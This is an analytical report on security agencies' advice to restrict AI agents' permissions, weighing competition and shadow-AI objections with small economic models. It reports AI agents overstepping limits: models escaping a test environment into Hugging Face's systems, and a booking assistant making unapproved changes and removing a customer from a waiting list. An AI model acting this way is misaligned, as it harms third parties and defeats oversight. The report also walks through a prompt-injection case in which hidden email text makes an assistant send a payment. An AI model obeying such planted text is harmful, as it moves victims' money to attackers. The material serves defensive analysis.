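# Commercial pressure, unapproved AI agents and the advice to restrict them

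## The advice to limit what language models may do

At first, language models produced text for people to read. Companies now connect them to email accounts, databases and payment systems, so a model's output can set off an action with no person in between. An *agent* is software in which a language model chooses an action, a tool carries it out and the result goes back to the model, repeating until the task ends. Since late 2025, cyber security agencies in the United Kingdom, Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand have advised organisations to keep agents away from *high-impact permissions*, which would do serious harm if misused, such as permission to make payments, delete data or change who has access. A central reason is prompt injection, an attack that has no reliable fix.

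Critics doubt that organisations can follow this advice. They argue that competitors deploy agents anyway, and that employees who cannot get a tool from their employer will find one themselves. The strength of this criticism depends on what the agencies ask for, and they ask for less than many critics suppose.

### How an email turns into a payment

A company might give its accounts clerk an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, including mail from strangers, and can send payments from the company's bank account. When the clerk asks it to deal with the new invoices, the software combines the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the contents of the emails into a single text. The model continues that text, and if the continuation has the form of a payment order, the software passes it to the bank.

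Suppose a stranger emails an invoice with a line hidden in white type on a white background, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and the balance should go to a new account at once. If the model treats this line as an instruction, it orders the payment. This is called *prompt injection*, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. The stranger doesn't have to break into any system, and the bank receives a valid order from an authorised one.

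Security engineers have an older name for this pattern, the *confused deputy*, which is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. The stranger isn't authorized to make payments, so he uses an email to trick the assistant, which is authorized, into making one for him. Without the payment permission, the same email could do little more than put a misleading summary on the clerk's screen.

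### Why the British agency expects no complete fix

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out the argument for limiting what language models may do in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published on 8 December 2025. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote it for security professionals who had dealt with SQL injection, a similar problem, and in his view had drawn the wrong lesson from it.

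A similar problem is SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. A website takes what a visitor types into a form and pastes it into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it, and so read or alter everything stored there. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains.

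A language model has no such separation. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one from all those before it. The clerk's request and the stranger's white text both reach it as tokens. Developers can train a model to give instructions more weight than anything in the data that resembles an instruction, mark the outside text as data, and run a detector over it first. David C grants that such measures make attacks harder, but argues that each imposes a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He is most sceptical of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly, and he tells buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection.

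Making attacks harder may not be enough, because a defence that works very well against accidents can still work poorly against someone who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. Suppose a defence blocks 99 of every 100 attempts, each independently of the others. An attacker who sends 300 variants still has about a 95 per cent chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Real attempts are not independent, and 300 of them are easier to detect than one. David C advises logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries.

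David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the attack less likely and limit the damage. He says designers should assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model has direct access to every tool the model can call, and should use ordinary deterministic code outside the model to constrain what those tools do. Some risk will remain, and if the system's security cannot tolerate it, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

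He says only that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never have a complete remedy, and he is describing current models. His argument is based on how the technology works and doesn't prove that a remedy is impossible. A model that did keep instructions and data apart would overturn it. Until somebody builds one, organisations have a reason to plan around the weakness.

For that planning, he passes on a rule from an exchange on X between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, the assistant should not be allowed to make payments from the company's account while it is reading an outsider's email, because the outsider is not allowed to make them.

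Applied strictly, the rule would keep the model's privileges lowered for as long as the stranger's text, or anything the model derived from it, remains in its working material. The text stays there after the model has read it, and a summary of the email may carry the injected instruction along. The accounts clerk's assistant could then read an invoice or pay one, but it could not go from reading to paying by itself. This is a problem because buyers want such an assistant to do both steps. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, among others, have published system designs that enforce limits of this sort in code, though the limits make the systems somewhat less useful.

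David C ends by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. By then, a large share of websites used databases, and few site owners had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches followed before better defaults spread. He fears a similar wave of breaches, since developers are now putting generative AI into most applications. The SQL injection wave subsided because a cure existed and programmers eventually used it, but prompt injection may have no such cure.

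### What six agencies ask for

The British post was one official's argument, whereas the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance from six agencies. The directorate wrote it with the American agencies CISA and NSA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published it on 1 May 2026, according to the New Zealand centre's page for the text, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026).

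The agencies' main advice is that organisations should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Organisations should also ask whether they need an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

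Between those two statements the agencies describe the risks of agents and then set out some ten pages of controls. These controls fit a little oddly with the opening, which limits agents to low-risk work, because some of them govern high-impact actions. The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Privileged actions should require credentials issued for the occasion. For high-stakes actions the agencies want several agents to agree and a human to approve as well. They also describe phased deployment, in which an organisation widens an agent's access and autonomy as evaluations justify it. The agencies probably mean that low-risk work is the starting point and the default, and that a person must approve anything beyond it.

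In one of their scenarios, an organisation deploys an agent to manage procurement approvals and vendor correspondence. "To reduce friction", it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and it reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and modifies contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The organisation is slow to notice because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent, which makes the audit logs look legitimate.

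This is the case of the accounts clerk's assistant on a larger scale, with a compromised tool in place of a line of white text in an email. The agencies constructed the scenario, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen. The compromise of a minor tool would have remained a minor problem if the agent had held only the access its task needed (the principle of *least privilege*), if the system had checked authority at each request, and if a person had released the payments. The decision that mattered was to give up these safeguards, which the organisation did for convenience and without pressure from a competitor.

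The rest of the guidance does not mention competitors either. The agencies acknowledge that agents bring powerful automation benefits, and they rank containment above efficiency, but they do not discuss organisations that lose business to less cautious rivals, or employees who adopt tools without permission. Their closest recommendation is that organisations keep a registry of trusted agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent that is not on it. This would stop an unregistered agent from logging in to the finance system under its own identity, but would not stop an employee from copying a contract into a chatbot on her own phone.

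### The Australian notices

The Australian Signals Directorate, its government's lead agency for cyber security, restated the advice twice in the following months, each time after an incident. In a notice of 24 July 2026, it responded to an OpenAI evaluation in which models had escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The directorate still encouraged organisations to continue exploring and adopting AI to improve their security, to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, and to expand an agent's privileges afterwards.

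ABC News reported the second incident on 10 August. An AI assistant asked to book gym classes had made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The day after the report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority, and to have a human review and approve what they do.

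Nobody attacked the gym-goer's assistant, and the directorate classes the episode as *specification gaming*, where an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. Part of the case for permission limits would therefore remain even with a perfect defence against prompt injection. The episode also shows a limit of the advice. Booking a gym class sounds like the low-risk task that the agencies recommend, but the person who lost a place on the waiting list had not granted the assistant any permission.

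The advice seems not to have changed since. On 21 October, Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* still summarised it for small firms as starting small and widening access only as trust builds. In its annual report six days later, the directorate named the unintended actions of AI agents as a new threat.

### A ban and a permission limit are different things

A *ban* forbids a tool outright, while a *permission limit* allows it but narrows what it may read or do. Under a ban, the accounts clerk loses her assistant but still has a full inbox and a consumer chatbot on her phone. A permission limit lets her keep most of the help, because the assistant still reads the invoices, compares them with the orders and fills in the payment forms, which she then submits.

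The official texts mostly advise organisations to limit what language models may do, not to ban them. The six agencies describe how to deploy agents, which suggests they don't want organisations to refuse the technology. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* notes that Australia's binding rules on frontier AI for government bodies are not a blanket ban on advanced AI for cyber defence. Some official advice comes closer to prohibition. David C would keep language models out of a use whose remaining risk is intolerable. Another NCSC post, reported in Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, calls an agent "not ready for deployment" if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. These bans apply to a particular use or system, and each has a condition that the organisation might later meet.

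Much of the criticism is not about this advice. In *Challenge of uncontrolled AI use*, Steve Timothy, a cyber security director at Ricoh UK, warns that a blanket ban "can simply push usage underground", where security teams lose sight of it while the demand remains. He recommends approved tools that fit real workflows and come with clear rules on data. An employer could follow both his recommendation and the six-agency guidance.

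The distinction does not always hold, though, because a permission limit on a tool can amount to a ban on a task. If the clerk wants routine invoices paid automatically, an assistant that stops before making the payment does not meet her need. She might then set up her own agent, such as the open-source OpenClaw, and give it her login. Some employees go to that trouble when they lack a tool, but evidence about bans does not establish whether they also do so when the tool they have is missing a permission.

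### The objections from competition and displacement

The objection from competition is that a firm that restricts its agents will lose business to firms that do not. Suppose two companies process invoices for clients. One has a person approve each payment, while the other lets its agents pay without approval. The second is faster and cheaper. Its extra risk is a rare loss that may not happen for years and may fall partly on clients, banks or insurers. Clients can compare the two companies' prices but cannot easily check what their agents are allowed to do. The careful firm therefore loses invoices to the careless one, and its restraint does not make the clients safer. On this view, following the advice is worthwhile for a firm only if its competitors follow it too.

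It is hard to find a named critic of the guidance who makes this commercial version of the argument. TechRadar's *Tackling Shadow AI* comes close, observing that pressure on organisations to adopt AI quickly can have unintended results, but it doesn't conclude that firms should yield to that pressure. When the Australian directorate published its annual threat report on 27 October 2026, The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* quoted the defence minister, Richard Marles, making a related point more firmly. He said that people need to engage with AI and that there is "no turning the clock back". Marles was talking about attackers, who already use AI to find weaknesses, so his remark supports using AI in defence. It doesn't justify letting an agent pay invoices unsupervised, and it is a much weaker argument against permission limits than the commercial version.

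A common objection to restriction is *displacement*, in which an employee who is refused a tool switches to an unapproved one. She still wants the tool because it saves her time, and substitutes are easy to reach in a browser because no list of blocked sites covers them all. If she moves to one, the company's data goes to a service with which it has no contract, through an account it cannot monitor, and with none of the limits it would have placed on its own tool. In its strongest form, the objection is that the restriction makes the organisation less safe than it was, even though it appears safer because the logs record less use.

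The subtitle of DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* (2026) suggests that saying no to generative AI "could be the biggest security risk of all". *Shadow AI* is the industry's term for *unsanctioned use*, which means using AI tools at work that the employer has not approved. DNV predicts that organisations offering simple, safe and approved ways to use AI will have the most control and the fewest incidents, and that those with the strictest bans will do worse.

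DNV sells cyber security services, and Ricoh UK, Timothy's employer, and CyberSmart are also vendors. In Professional Security's *NCSC on 'Shadow AI'*, CyberSmart's chief executive, Jamie Akhtar, says that simply banning AI is unlikely to solve the problem and recommends that small firms turn to a managed service provider. Companies that sell help with governing AI can be expected to conclude that this works better than a ban, because they have a commercial interest in it.

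The NCSC has no such product, and it accepts much of the objection. In a post of 7 September 2026, the agency advised organisations to reduce unsanctioned use but not to expect to eliminate it. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. He wants them to talk openly with staff about the tools staff would like and to set clear guardrails for using AI securely. The agency took much the same view before agents were a concern. In *Spotlight on shadow IT*, Simon B (2023) told organisations that technical controls were only part of the answer to unapproved technology of any kind, and that they should find out which needs led staff to use it.

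The NCSC, which helped write the restriction advice, also holds that refusals alone will not contain the problem. The two positions are compatible if the employer provides an *approved alternative*, a permitted tool for the same work, and limits what that tool may do. While DNV attributes the problem to refusals, the NCSC attributes it to policies that have not kept pace with what staff need, which can happen even in a company that has forbidden nothing.

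The vendors' interest is therefore more reason to doubt the size of displacement than its existence. Chismon's remark establishes that blocking will be incomplete, but not that the employees who get around a block outweigh those who comply with it. Concluding that restriction increases total risk requires comparing the two groups. DNV addresses one side of this comparison but gives no figures. It says that the cost of providing approved tools is measurable and that the cost of ignoring shadow AI is "incalculable".

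## What simple models predict about competition and bans

The competition objection depends on how much business a firm would gain by dropping its restrictions, and the displacement objection depends on how many employees would get around a ban and what they would do then. A small model with invented numbers can show which of these factors matter and how large they would have to be for either objection to succeed, but it cannot estimate their actual size.

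### Two firms that process invoices

Each of the two invoice companies can restrict its agents, with a person approving every payment, or deploy them to pay on their own. If both restrict, each earns a profit of 10. If one deploys alone, it earns 14 − L and its rival earns 7. If both deploy, each earns 11 − L. L is the deploying firm's own expected loss, which is the chance of a wrongful payment multiplied by what it would cost the firm. The table gives firm A's profit first and firm B's second.

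| | B restricts | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 10, 10 | 7, 14 − L |
| A deploys | 14 − L, 7 | 11 − L, 11 − L |

These profits follow from assuming that deployment saves a firm 1 in labour and that a firm that deploys alone also takes business worth 3 from its rival by charging less. When both deploy, neither can undercut the other, so each keeps only the saving.

If firm B restricts, firm A gets 14 − L by deploying and 10 by restricting. If B deploys, A gets 11 − L by deploying and 7 by restricting. In both cases, A does better by deploying whenever L is below 4. Game theorists call such a choice *dominant* because it is best whatever the other side does.

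With L at 2, both firms therefore deploy and earn 9 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had restricted. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off, and it holds for any L between 1 and 4. A promise to restrict would not solve the problem, because a firm that broke it while its rival kept it would earn 12 instead of 10. When L is below 1, there is no dilemma because both firms earn more when both deploy. When L is above 4, restricting is the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does. Against a rival that deploys, a firm earns 7 by restricting and would earn less by deploying.

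So the objection from competition is weakest for the permissions that could damage a firm most, which are the ones the security agencies worry about. It is strongest for moderate risks in a business where clients switch easily. The dilemma covers a range of 3 in the value of L because a firm that deploys alone takes business worth 3. If long contracts kept most clients in place and a lone deployer could take only 1, restricting would become the dominant strategy once L passed 2.

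Better permission limits have a similar effect. If the restricted firm's clerk could approve routine payments in batches, the firm would recover part of the labour saving and could charge less, which would reduce its rival's advantage.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms that use AI to replace workers. In its model, automating is a dominant strategy and no voluntary agreement to limit layoffs is self-enforcing. The harm is the drop in consumer spending when workers lose their income, so the model supports the logic of the invoice game but provides no evidence about the size of L.

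### When customers bear part of the loss

A wrongful payment may cost the client or its bank more than it costs the firm whose agent made it. Suppose each firm that deploys causes a total expected loss of 6. If the firm bears all of it, L is 6 and both firms restrict. If the firm bears half, L is 3, both deploy, and each earns 8 while its clients lose 3.

If contracts shift nine tenths of the loss to clients, L falls to 0.6 and each firm earns 10.4 when both deploy, more than it would under joint restriction. Each firm's clients lose 5.4, less whatever they save through lower prices. The firms then have no reason to want an agreement on restraint, because competition no longer leaves them worse off. An industry code might attract them when L is 3, but when L is 0.6 someone else would have to impose it.

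Making firms pay for the whole loss would bring L back to 6 and end deployment. But if the total loss were 3, deploying would still be dominant under full liability, even though it saves only 1 in labour. A rule that binds both firms would help them in that case.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, studies losses to outsiders in a model of one firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment raises output, but it also gives attackers more ways in and increases the damage they can do. In a numerical illustration, a firm that faced no security risk would deploy at an intensity of 4. With breach losses scaled to IBM's figures for financial services, the firm would choose 1.84. If a breach also cost outsiders as much as it cost the firm, a regulator who could control only deployment would choose 0.26. Choi assumed the size of the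 outsiders' losses, and the intensity units have no meaning outside the model. However large those losses are relative to the firm's, though, the firm in the model deploys AI at least as widely as is socially optimal.

Choi treats limits on deployment as a fallback for regulators who cannot get firms to contain the damage from a breach. Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access. Under least privilege, where each system gets only the access its task requires, access no longer grows with capability, and firms can profitably deploy more AI as it improves. This supports permission limits over bans, but mostly by assumption, because the model leaves out the firm's losses from work that narrower permissions prevent.

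The calculation does not include rivals. Choi notes that competition might lead firms to adopt a system that lowers their own value, but leaves that case to future research.

### When one firm's weakness reaches another

In the invoice game, a careful firm loses business to a careless one but is not harmed by the careless firm's breaches. In practice, breaches can spread from one firm to another. For example, a supplier's hijacked agent might send altered invoices from the supplier's genuine address to every customer.

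*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002; published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 2003) analyses this kind of spillover using the example of two airlines. Each airline decides whether to pay to screen the bags its own passengers check in, but neither has time to screen bags transferred from the other's flights.

In the worked example, an airline that does not screen has a 0.2 chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own bags, an expected loss of 200. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 0.1 chance that a transferred bag explodes. Screening costs 185 and removes only the first risk.

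If the other airline screens, it is worth paying 185 to avoid an expected loss of 200. If the other does not, an airline that screens expects to lose 285, which is 185 for screening plus 100 from transferred bags. An airline that doesn't screen expects to lose 280 (200 + 0.8 × 100) rather than 300, because Kunreuther and Heal count two bombs as no worse than one, so it is better off not screening. The model therefore has two stable outcomes. Either both airlines screen at a cost of 185 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280.

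This coordination problem is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, because an airline that trusts the other to screen wants to screen as well. A small incentive can solve it. By Kunreuther and Heal's formula, a fine of just over 5 for not screening would make screening the better choice whatever the other airline did. In the invoice game with L at 2, the fine would have to exceed 2, a fifth of what a firm earns when both firms restrict. If screening cost between 200 and 280, however, the airlines too would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

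Kunreuther and Heal find a worse problem in computer networks, where one infected machine can reach all the others. An owner will protect a machine regardless of what other owners do only if protection costs less than a certain threshold. With their two probabilities unchanged, that threshold falls from 180 for two machines to about 77 for ten, and it approaches zero as the network grows.

The airline model's conclusion applies only partly to firms that buy agents. An airline's screening does nothing about transferred bags, but a permission limit works against an injected instruction from any source. If the clerk has to approve each payment, she has a chance to catch the altered invoice whether it came from a stranger or a trusted supplier's agent. Careless partners may give a firm more reason to keep the limit. The model fits better when a firm's data is in a partner's systems, because the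 firm's own limits don't protect it there.

The airlines in the model also do not compete for passengers, so an airline that screens loses only what it pays for screening. Kunreuther and Heal mention customers only when they discuss remedies. They suggest that the airlines' trade association could require screening and that its members could refuse transferred bags from airlines that did not comply. Large clients could similarly refuse to buy from invoice processors whose agents pay without approval, although the clients would need a way to check.

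### Races to build AI

Researchers have also argued that competition among AI developers erodes safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

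Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. With n teams, the team would have won anyway in one case in n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

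With two teams and both μ and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the probability rises to 80 per cent. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety. If two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

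A firm that only buys agents is in a different position from a team in the race. The winner of the race takes everything, whereas the invoice firm that keeps its restrictions loses 3 out of 10. A disaster in the race ruins every team, but a wrongful payment mainly hurts one firm and its clients, and a rival may pick up some of those clients. The buyer can also withdraw a permission next month, and its rivals can buy the same agent from the same vendor, so an early lead may not last. The race model gives a reason to expect more corner-cutting when there are more competitors, but its probabilities of disaster can't be used to estimate the risks of invoice processing.

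A later game adds timing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces a two-company race by Domingos and Han in which each company chooses safe or unsafe development in every round. Against a safe rival, the payoff is 2.4 for the unsafe choice and 1.0 for the safe one. Against an unsafe rival, the payoffs are 2.0 and 0.6. The unsafe choice also moves a company forward by 1.5 steps instead of 1. Its only disadvantage comes later, from risk that the company accumulates for itself. Buyers of agents may also see the gains before the harm, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit could then act as though L were below 4 when it is not.

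### A ban in a company of 1,000

Displacement concerns a single employer and its staff, in this example a company with 1,000 employees. The numbers are again invented. One unit of exposure is the expected loss from one employee who uses an approved tool with broad permissions. The *relative risk*, r, is the expected loss from one unsanctioned user in the same units, so an r of 2 means an unsanctioned user is twice as dangerous as that employee.

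If the company approves a tool with broad permissions, 600 employees use it and 100 use something unsanctioned, so exposure is 600 + 100r. If the company bans AI tools, 350 employees use unsanctioned ones and the rest use none, so exposure is 350r. The ban raises exposure only if r is greater than 2.4.

The threshold is 2.4 because the ban moves 250 of the 600 approved users to unsanctioned tools, and 600 divided by 250 is 2.4. The 100 people who used unsanctioned tools all along cancel out because they are present in both cases. If only one in ten approved users moved, r would have to exceed 10 for the ban to backfire. If half moved, it would have to exceed 2, and if everyone moved, it would have to exceed 1. DNV's warning that refusal could be the biggest risk of all therefore requires that a large share of approved users move to unsanctioned tools, that the relative risk be high, or that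 both be moderately high.

The company could instead approve the tool with a permission limit. Suppose the limit cuts the risk per approved user to 0.3 but annoys 50 people into switching to an unsanctioned tool. That leaves 550 approved users and 150 unsanctioned ones, so the exposure is 165 + 150r.

| Relative risk r | Broad approval | Ban | Permission limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 650 | 175 | 240 |
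| 1 | 700 | 350 | 315 |
| 2.4 | 840 | 840 | 525 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,750 | 915 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 3,500 | 1,665 |

The permission limit beats both alternatives for any r between 0.825 and 8.7. Below that range, unsanctioned users are so harmless that the company does best with no approved tool. Above it, they are so dangerous that the harm from even 50 more of them outweighs the benefit of safer approved use.

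This wide range depends on the limit driving few people away. If it drove away 200 of the 600 approved users instead of 50, and the risk per remaining user stayed at 0.3, exposure under the limit would be 120 + 300r. A ban would be better for every r below 2.4 and broad approval for every r above it, so the limit would never be the best choice. A limit that blocks the task people wanted the tool for could plausibly drive away that many users.

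It is unclear whether r is above or below 1. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot on her phone may leak it, but the chatbot cannot make payments, whereas an approved agent with broad permissions can. But an employee who installs her own agent and gives it her login creates most of the approved agent's dangers with none of the monitoring.

The average therefore depends on the mix of users. Suppose a chatbot user carries half the risk of an approved user and someone with a homemade agent carries ten times as much as an approved user. If one in seven unsanctioned users at a company runs an agent, r is about 1.9 and the ban lowers exposure. If two in seven do, r is about 3.2 and the ban raises it. A survey that counts everyone who uses unapproved AI, but doesn't record what they use it for, can't be used to distinguish between these two cases.

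A ban can also lower total exposure while increasing the part that the employer cannot monitor. With r at 1, a ban cuts total exposure from 700 to 350 but raises unmonitored exposure from 100 to 350.

Applying the model to a real employer requires the number of approved and unsanctioned users before a restriction, the share of approved users who switch to unsanctioned tools after it, and the relative risk of those tools. For permission limits, it also requires the reduction in risk per user and the number of people the limits drive away. Surveys and device logs offer partial estimates of how many users switch, but relative risk is harder to observe. The model also leaves out the value of work done with AI. Under the ban, 350 people stop using AI altogether, and their employer loses whatever value their use had.

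The model also assumes that r is the same under every policy. People who defy a ban may be more careless, or more skilled, than those who used unsanctioned tools while an approved one was available. They may also use different tools, since people banned from using a coding agent turn to different substitutes than people banned from using a chatbot.

### Does prohibition leave risk unchanged?

Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, study employees who use personal accounts on services such as ChatGPT for work, and report that prohibiting this leaves residual risk close to the baseline. Their result comes from a scoring model whose construction all but guarantees it. The same result would be strong evidence for displacement if it came from observing employees.

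They begin by reviewing 30 documents, of which 24 are research studies and 6 are frameworks or standards. They then define five levels of governance, from prohibition at Level 1 to "optimized" governance at Level 5. The levels differ in how many of seven families of technical controls they include. One family blocks confidential data from leaving the company, another restricts access to AI websites, and others manage cloud services and control who may read what. Level 1 is a written ban with none of the seven, Level 3 has three, and Level 5 has all of them.

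The model's main measure is a gap, the share of existing governance frameworks that an employer cannot enforce on personal accounts. Bello and Hastings estimate how much of the relevant risk the frameworks cover on paper, then assume that only a quarter of this coverage remains enforceable when the employee owns the account. This gives a gap of about 0.77 at Level 1. For the higher levels, they multiply 0.77 by 1 − 0.9 × T, where T is the share of the seven control families in place. The gap is about 0.47 at Level 3 and 0.08 at Level 5.

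At Level 1, T is zero, so the formula returns the starting value of 0.77. Prohibition is close to the baseline because Bello and Hastings use it as the baseline. The formula has no term for how many employees obey a ban, so a ban that everyone followed would receive the same score as one that everyone ignored.

An employer that also blocked AI websites would have one of the seven control families, and the formula would give it a gap of about 0.67. Many people would still call that policy a ban, but it doesn't match any of the five levels.

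Bello and Hastings drew the weights for individual controls from studies and industry reports, but they judged the coverage of the frameworks themselves, and a single researcher coded the literature. They also assumed that a quarter of the coverage is enforceable. When they varied that share from 0.15 to 0.40, the Level 1 gap ranged between 0.63 and 0.86, and the gap always narrowed at each higher level. They acknowledge that the model's structure makes this narrowing inevitable, and they describe the model as "directional and parameterized rather than empirical".

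Their case against bans rests on the separate argument that a ban does not remove employees' reasons for wanting the tool. That may well be true, but the model does not test it. This distinction is easily lost when others cite the number. Canale and Soulis, who built a detector for unapproved agents, cite the model as showing that prohibition leaves risk near the baseline. They use this to support their statement that prohibition alone does not solve the problem.

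### Tools that make more tools

Counting users may miss a risk specific to agents. An employee who runs an unapproved agent for a month may end up with a dozen scripts, scheduled tasks and connectors to other software, none of which the company knows about. Some of these might call a language model and create more.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, model this growth. They call the things that agents leave behind artifacts. Each month, every user of an unapproved agent creates ρ new artifacts, and the organisation retires a share δ of the existing stock, either because somebody finds and removes them or because their owners abandon them. A share φ of the artifacts are agentic, and each of those creates σ further artifacts a month without a person's involvement. If X is the stock of artifacts and A the number of users, next month's stock is

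X(next) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X + ρ × A.

If retirement is faster than reproduction (δ greater than σφ), the stock levels off at ρ/(δ − σφ) artifacts per user. If reproduction is faster, the stock grows exponentially however few users there are, provided there is something to start from.

In their illustration, ρ is 0.5, so each user creates an artifact every two months, and δ is 0.05. Their results imply that σφ is 0.10, as it would be if, for example, a fifth of artifacts were agentic and each created a new one every two months. The stock then grows by at least 5 per cent a month and doubles in 14 months or less. If the organisation raises its retirement rate δ to 0.15, the stock stops growing at 0.5/(0.15 − 0.10), or 10 artifacts per employee once everyone has adopted an agent. Canale and Soulis point out that this is still ten times the level they assume for ordinary unapproved software, which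 people must acquire one item at a time.

The stock can reach that level without reproduction. With σφ at zero and retirement at its original 0.05, it also settles at 10 per employee (0.5/0.05), because agents make tools so easy to build. An organisation that doubts the reproduction part of the model would still have many unknown scripts to deal with, if the assumed creation rate is roughly right.

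Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, the rate at which agentic artifacts create others on their own, and they do not claim that any organisation has crossed the threshold. The evidence they cite shows agents taking more actions, not artifacts creating more artifacts. They also note that the model predicts exponential growth because its equation is linear, and that a real company would run into limits on computing budgets, employees' attention and the number of useful tasks. The evidence for the trends that make rapid growth plausible comes largely from analysts' forecasts and vendors' surveys.

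The model also gives every artifact equal weight. Ten scripts that reformat spreadsheets pose less risk than one that can pay invoices, so the number of artifacts is a poor guide to expected loss.

In this model, a ban could also fail by lowering the retirement rate, δ. Suppose σφ is 0.04, δ is 0.05, everyone uses an unapproved agent and the stock has settled at 50 artifacts per employee. A ban that halved the number of users would eventually halve the stock if nothing else changed. But if the remaining users hid their work and δ fell to 0.03, reproduction would outpace retirement and the stock would grow from 50 without limit. A ban might equally raise the retirement rate, because employees who fear getting caught may delete what they have built. Nobody has measured that effect either.

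Of the measures Canale and Soulis list, approved alternatives reduce the number of users, while least privilege and controls on which programs may run reduce the rates at which people and artifacts create new artifacts. Deliberately retiring artifacts requires finding them first, which is why Canale and Soulis built a detector. A company could also limit the creation of new artifacts by denying its approved agents permission to install software or schedule tasks.

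## Evidence on commercial pressure to deploy agents

In the invoice game, a firm that has a person approve every payment loses clients to a firm that does not. Real companies are in this position if they deploy agents, if they do so because their rivals have, and if rivalry also leads them to grant high-impact permissions. The agencies' advice is hard to follow mainly if rivalry affects permissions, since a firm can deploy agents widely without giving them access to its bank account. Plenty of evidence shows that firms deploy agents, and some weak evidence suggests that rivals are part of the reason. Nobody appears to have studied whether rivals' behaviour changes what firms allow their agents to do.

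### How many firms use agents

The consultancy McKinsey (2026) reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The online survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. About 36 per cent of respondents worked for firms that large, so the figure comes from roughly 620 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, much smaller than the 13-point rise. But an online survey is not a random sample, and the people who answered in 2026 may differ from those who answered in 2025.

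A firm can be scaling agents in one department and have none in the others. Among respondents from firms of all sizes, 12 per cent were scaling agents in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing. An agent that searches a company's documents may hold no high-impact permissions.

The share of US businesses using AI of any kind rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey data reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 92 per cent of executives reported widespread or moderate use of autonomous agents. Okta, which sells software that controls who can log in to what, commissioned the survey of 292 executives in March 2026. The survey question defined agents as systems that act without human intervention,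 but gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples. Many people use these products as assistants that suggest text or code, so an executive whose staff draft emails with Copilot could truthfully answer that the company uses autonomous agents.

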